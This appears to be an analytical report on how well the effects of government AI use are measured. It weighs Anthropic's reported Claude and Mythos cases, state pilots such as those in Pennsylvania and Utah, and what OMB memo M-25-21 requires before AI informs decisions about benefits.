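In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Before a team can release new code, someone has to review, test and integrate it. If those steps take as long as before, faster coding mostly leaves more code waiting for release. The problem is probably worse in an agency where each release also needs a security review, so an agency should count the releases that reach the public as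 well as the hours its developers save.

There is less evidence on office work. The British Department for Business and Trade evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, in a 2025 report. Staff reported that it saved them time. Those using Copilot summarized documents faster and better than those without it, but analyzed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, though measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation.

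American states have mostly measured time and satisfaction. Pennsylvania trained 175 employees to use ChatGPT and reported that they saved an average of 95 minutes when they used it to draft or summarize long documents (McCue, 2026, *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use*). The state also uses AI to check the documents that people submit when they apply for food assistance (Nihill, 2026, *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout*). The AI flags blurry or incorrect documents so that applicants can send better copies. The benefit of this use would be easier to measure, since the state could count how many applications no longer stall because of a bad document.

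In a ChatGPT trial by the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer (2025), automated searches identified millions of dollars in potential unclaimed property. This result is more concrete than hours saved, but finding potential unclaimed property doesn't mean the money was returned to its owners, and staff might have found some of it anyway.

Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that works on government technology, reviewed AI use across the states and found that robust measurement of savings and outcomes "remains limited". Utah, Pennsylvania and North Carolina were among its seven leading states, so the evidence elsewhere is probably weaker. Axios' *AI use booms in states, with mixed results* (2026) reports that AI might create more work for government staff in the short term.

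### The other cases Anthropic reported

Anthropic's October announcement gives five more results without naming the governments involved.

| Who used Claude | Reported result | Comparison given | Claude product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's technology team | Responded to a ransomware attack in 8 minutes | "the usual 2-3 days" | Not named |
| A state developer | Moved nearly 900 API methods to a new framework in two days | A plan that allowed a month | Not named |
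| A federal security team | Found and patched a flaw in about two days | A human test a month earlier had missed it | Claude Mythos |
| A state IT director | Documented 12 old code repositories, mapped 467 database tables and flagged 27 risks | None | Claude Code |
| A security specialist at a major agency | Found and patched bugs in critical financial systems | None | Not named |

Anthropic does not attribute any of these results to Claude for Government. The documentation case could have involved it if the work took place after 7 July.

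If Anthropic's comparison is fair, Claude made the response to the ransomware attack at least 360 times faster. But "respond" could mean anything from disconnecting an infected computer, which a team can do in eight minutes, to restoring every system from backups, which would almost certainly take longer. Anthropic also compares one attack with a typical one, and this attack may have been unusually simple. Anthropic doesn't describe what Claude did, and no state appears to have published its own account.

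**The code migration.** API methods are the individual operations that a program offers to other programs, such as looking up a licence number. This claim is easier to check because the 900 methods moved can be counted. The comparison with a month is weaker, because the month was an estimate that may have included testing, approvals and a margin for delays. Moving 900 methods in two eight-hour days means almost one a minute, which is too fast for the developer to have reviewed each one carefully, so the quality of the result depends heavily on automated tests. Anthropic does not say whether the new version passed them or is now in use.

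Human testers missed a flaw that would have let an attacker take over a critical production system, and a team using Mythos found it. This is the strongest of the cases, because security staff can confirm the flaw by reproducing it and both groups had examined the system. But the two groups may not have had the same time or access. Human testers often have only a few days and may attack a system from outside, while an AI model may get to read its source code. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to choose a case in which Mythos did better. To compare them properly, an agency would have to give both groups the same systems and count the flaws each missed and the false alarms each raised.

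The documentation case has no measure of accuracy. The IT director could get one with fairly little work by having someone who knows the old systems check a sample of the 467 tables and all 27 risks.

### Mythos for public-sector defenders

Mythos is Anthropic's most advanced cybersecurity model. Anthropic at first limited access to it because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. On 30 November, Anthropic opened the latest version, Mythos 5.2, to verified US public-sector security teams through Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud, where Mythos had not been available before. Approved customers could also use the model for the first time on work subject to the ITAR export rules.

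Even if an agency already uses Claude, the owner or administrator of its account has to apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program before a team can get access. The federal team in the October announcement must have gotten Mythos some other way, since its work came before the GovCloud opening.

Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 finds more vulnerabilities than earlier models and is better at reproducing and fixing them. The company emphasizes exploit chains, in which an attacker combines several weaknesses that look minor on their own. For example, one flaw might reveal a staff member's username and another might allow unlimited password guesses. A reviewer who checks one service at a time can easily miss the combination.

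The evidence comes from organizations that had early access. Some of them reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, which could range from trivial to critical. One analyst at Booz Allen, a large government contractor, used an earlier version to review eight production systems, with code in 138 repositories, in twelve days. The company estimates that this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

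In June, Anthropic had already offered states $100,000 in credits to test the model and invited them and other government bodies to join a cyber defence group limited to 100 members, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). By October, more than half the states had taken part in Anthropic's programme for state and local cyber defence, which appears to be the same group. Anthropic has not said what the states found or how much of it they fixed.

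Fixing the flaws may be harder than finding them. Mythos can draft a fix, but the agency still has to check, test and install it, sometimes by taking a public service offline. *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026) cites experts who say state and local governments should treat outages as a "new normal" because of the increase in discoveries. A city with two security staff may gain little from a list of 500 flaws unless it can tell which ten to fix first. Leaving the rest unfixed is still risky because attackers also have AI models that can find them.

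### Before AI informs a decision about benefits

Saving time alone does not justify using Claude in a decision about someone's disability payments. Federal agencies must also follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memo sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding who receives important federal benefits, but an agency can determine that a particular use does not meet the definition.

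For a high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment, under conditions close to those of real use
- assess the likely impact in writing, including the expected benefit, the quality of the data and the effects on privacy and rights
- monitor performance and harmful effects after deployment
- train the people who operate the system and keep a human accountable for it
- offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
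- seek feedback from users and the public

Agencies had a year to apply these practices to existing uses, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if following it would seriously obstruct critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt under certain conditions.

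Whether the rules apply depends on how staff use Claude. If a caseworker uses Claude's summary of a claim only to find the right pages, and then reads them, the caseworker is still deciding from the file. If the caseworker reads only the summary and denies the claim, Claude's output has arguably become a principal basis for the decision. The agency therefore has to set its own rules for how staff use Claude and check that busy staff follow them.

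None of the results Anthropic reported in October would satisfy the testing requirement for this use, because they don't show how often Claude leaves out or misstates something important when it summarizes a claim. The benefits office would have to measure this itself, perhaps by having Claude summarize several hundred closed cases and asking experienced caseworkers to grade the summaries without seeing the original decisions.

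In a similar, earlier project with its tax commission, Utah compared AI products from four suppliers between July 2024 and February 2025 to see whether they could give trustworthy and consistent answers. According to the Utah Division of Technology Services (2025), accuracy rose from 73% in the first phase to 97% in the second, and the commission then put a system into use. At 97% accuracy, an office that asked 10,000 questions a year would get about 300 wrong answers. M-25-21 sets no minimum score, so each agency has to decide whether that is good enough, given the harm a mistake could do, and who will catch the errors.
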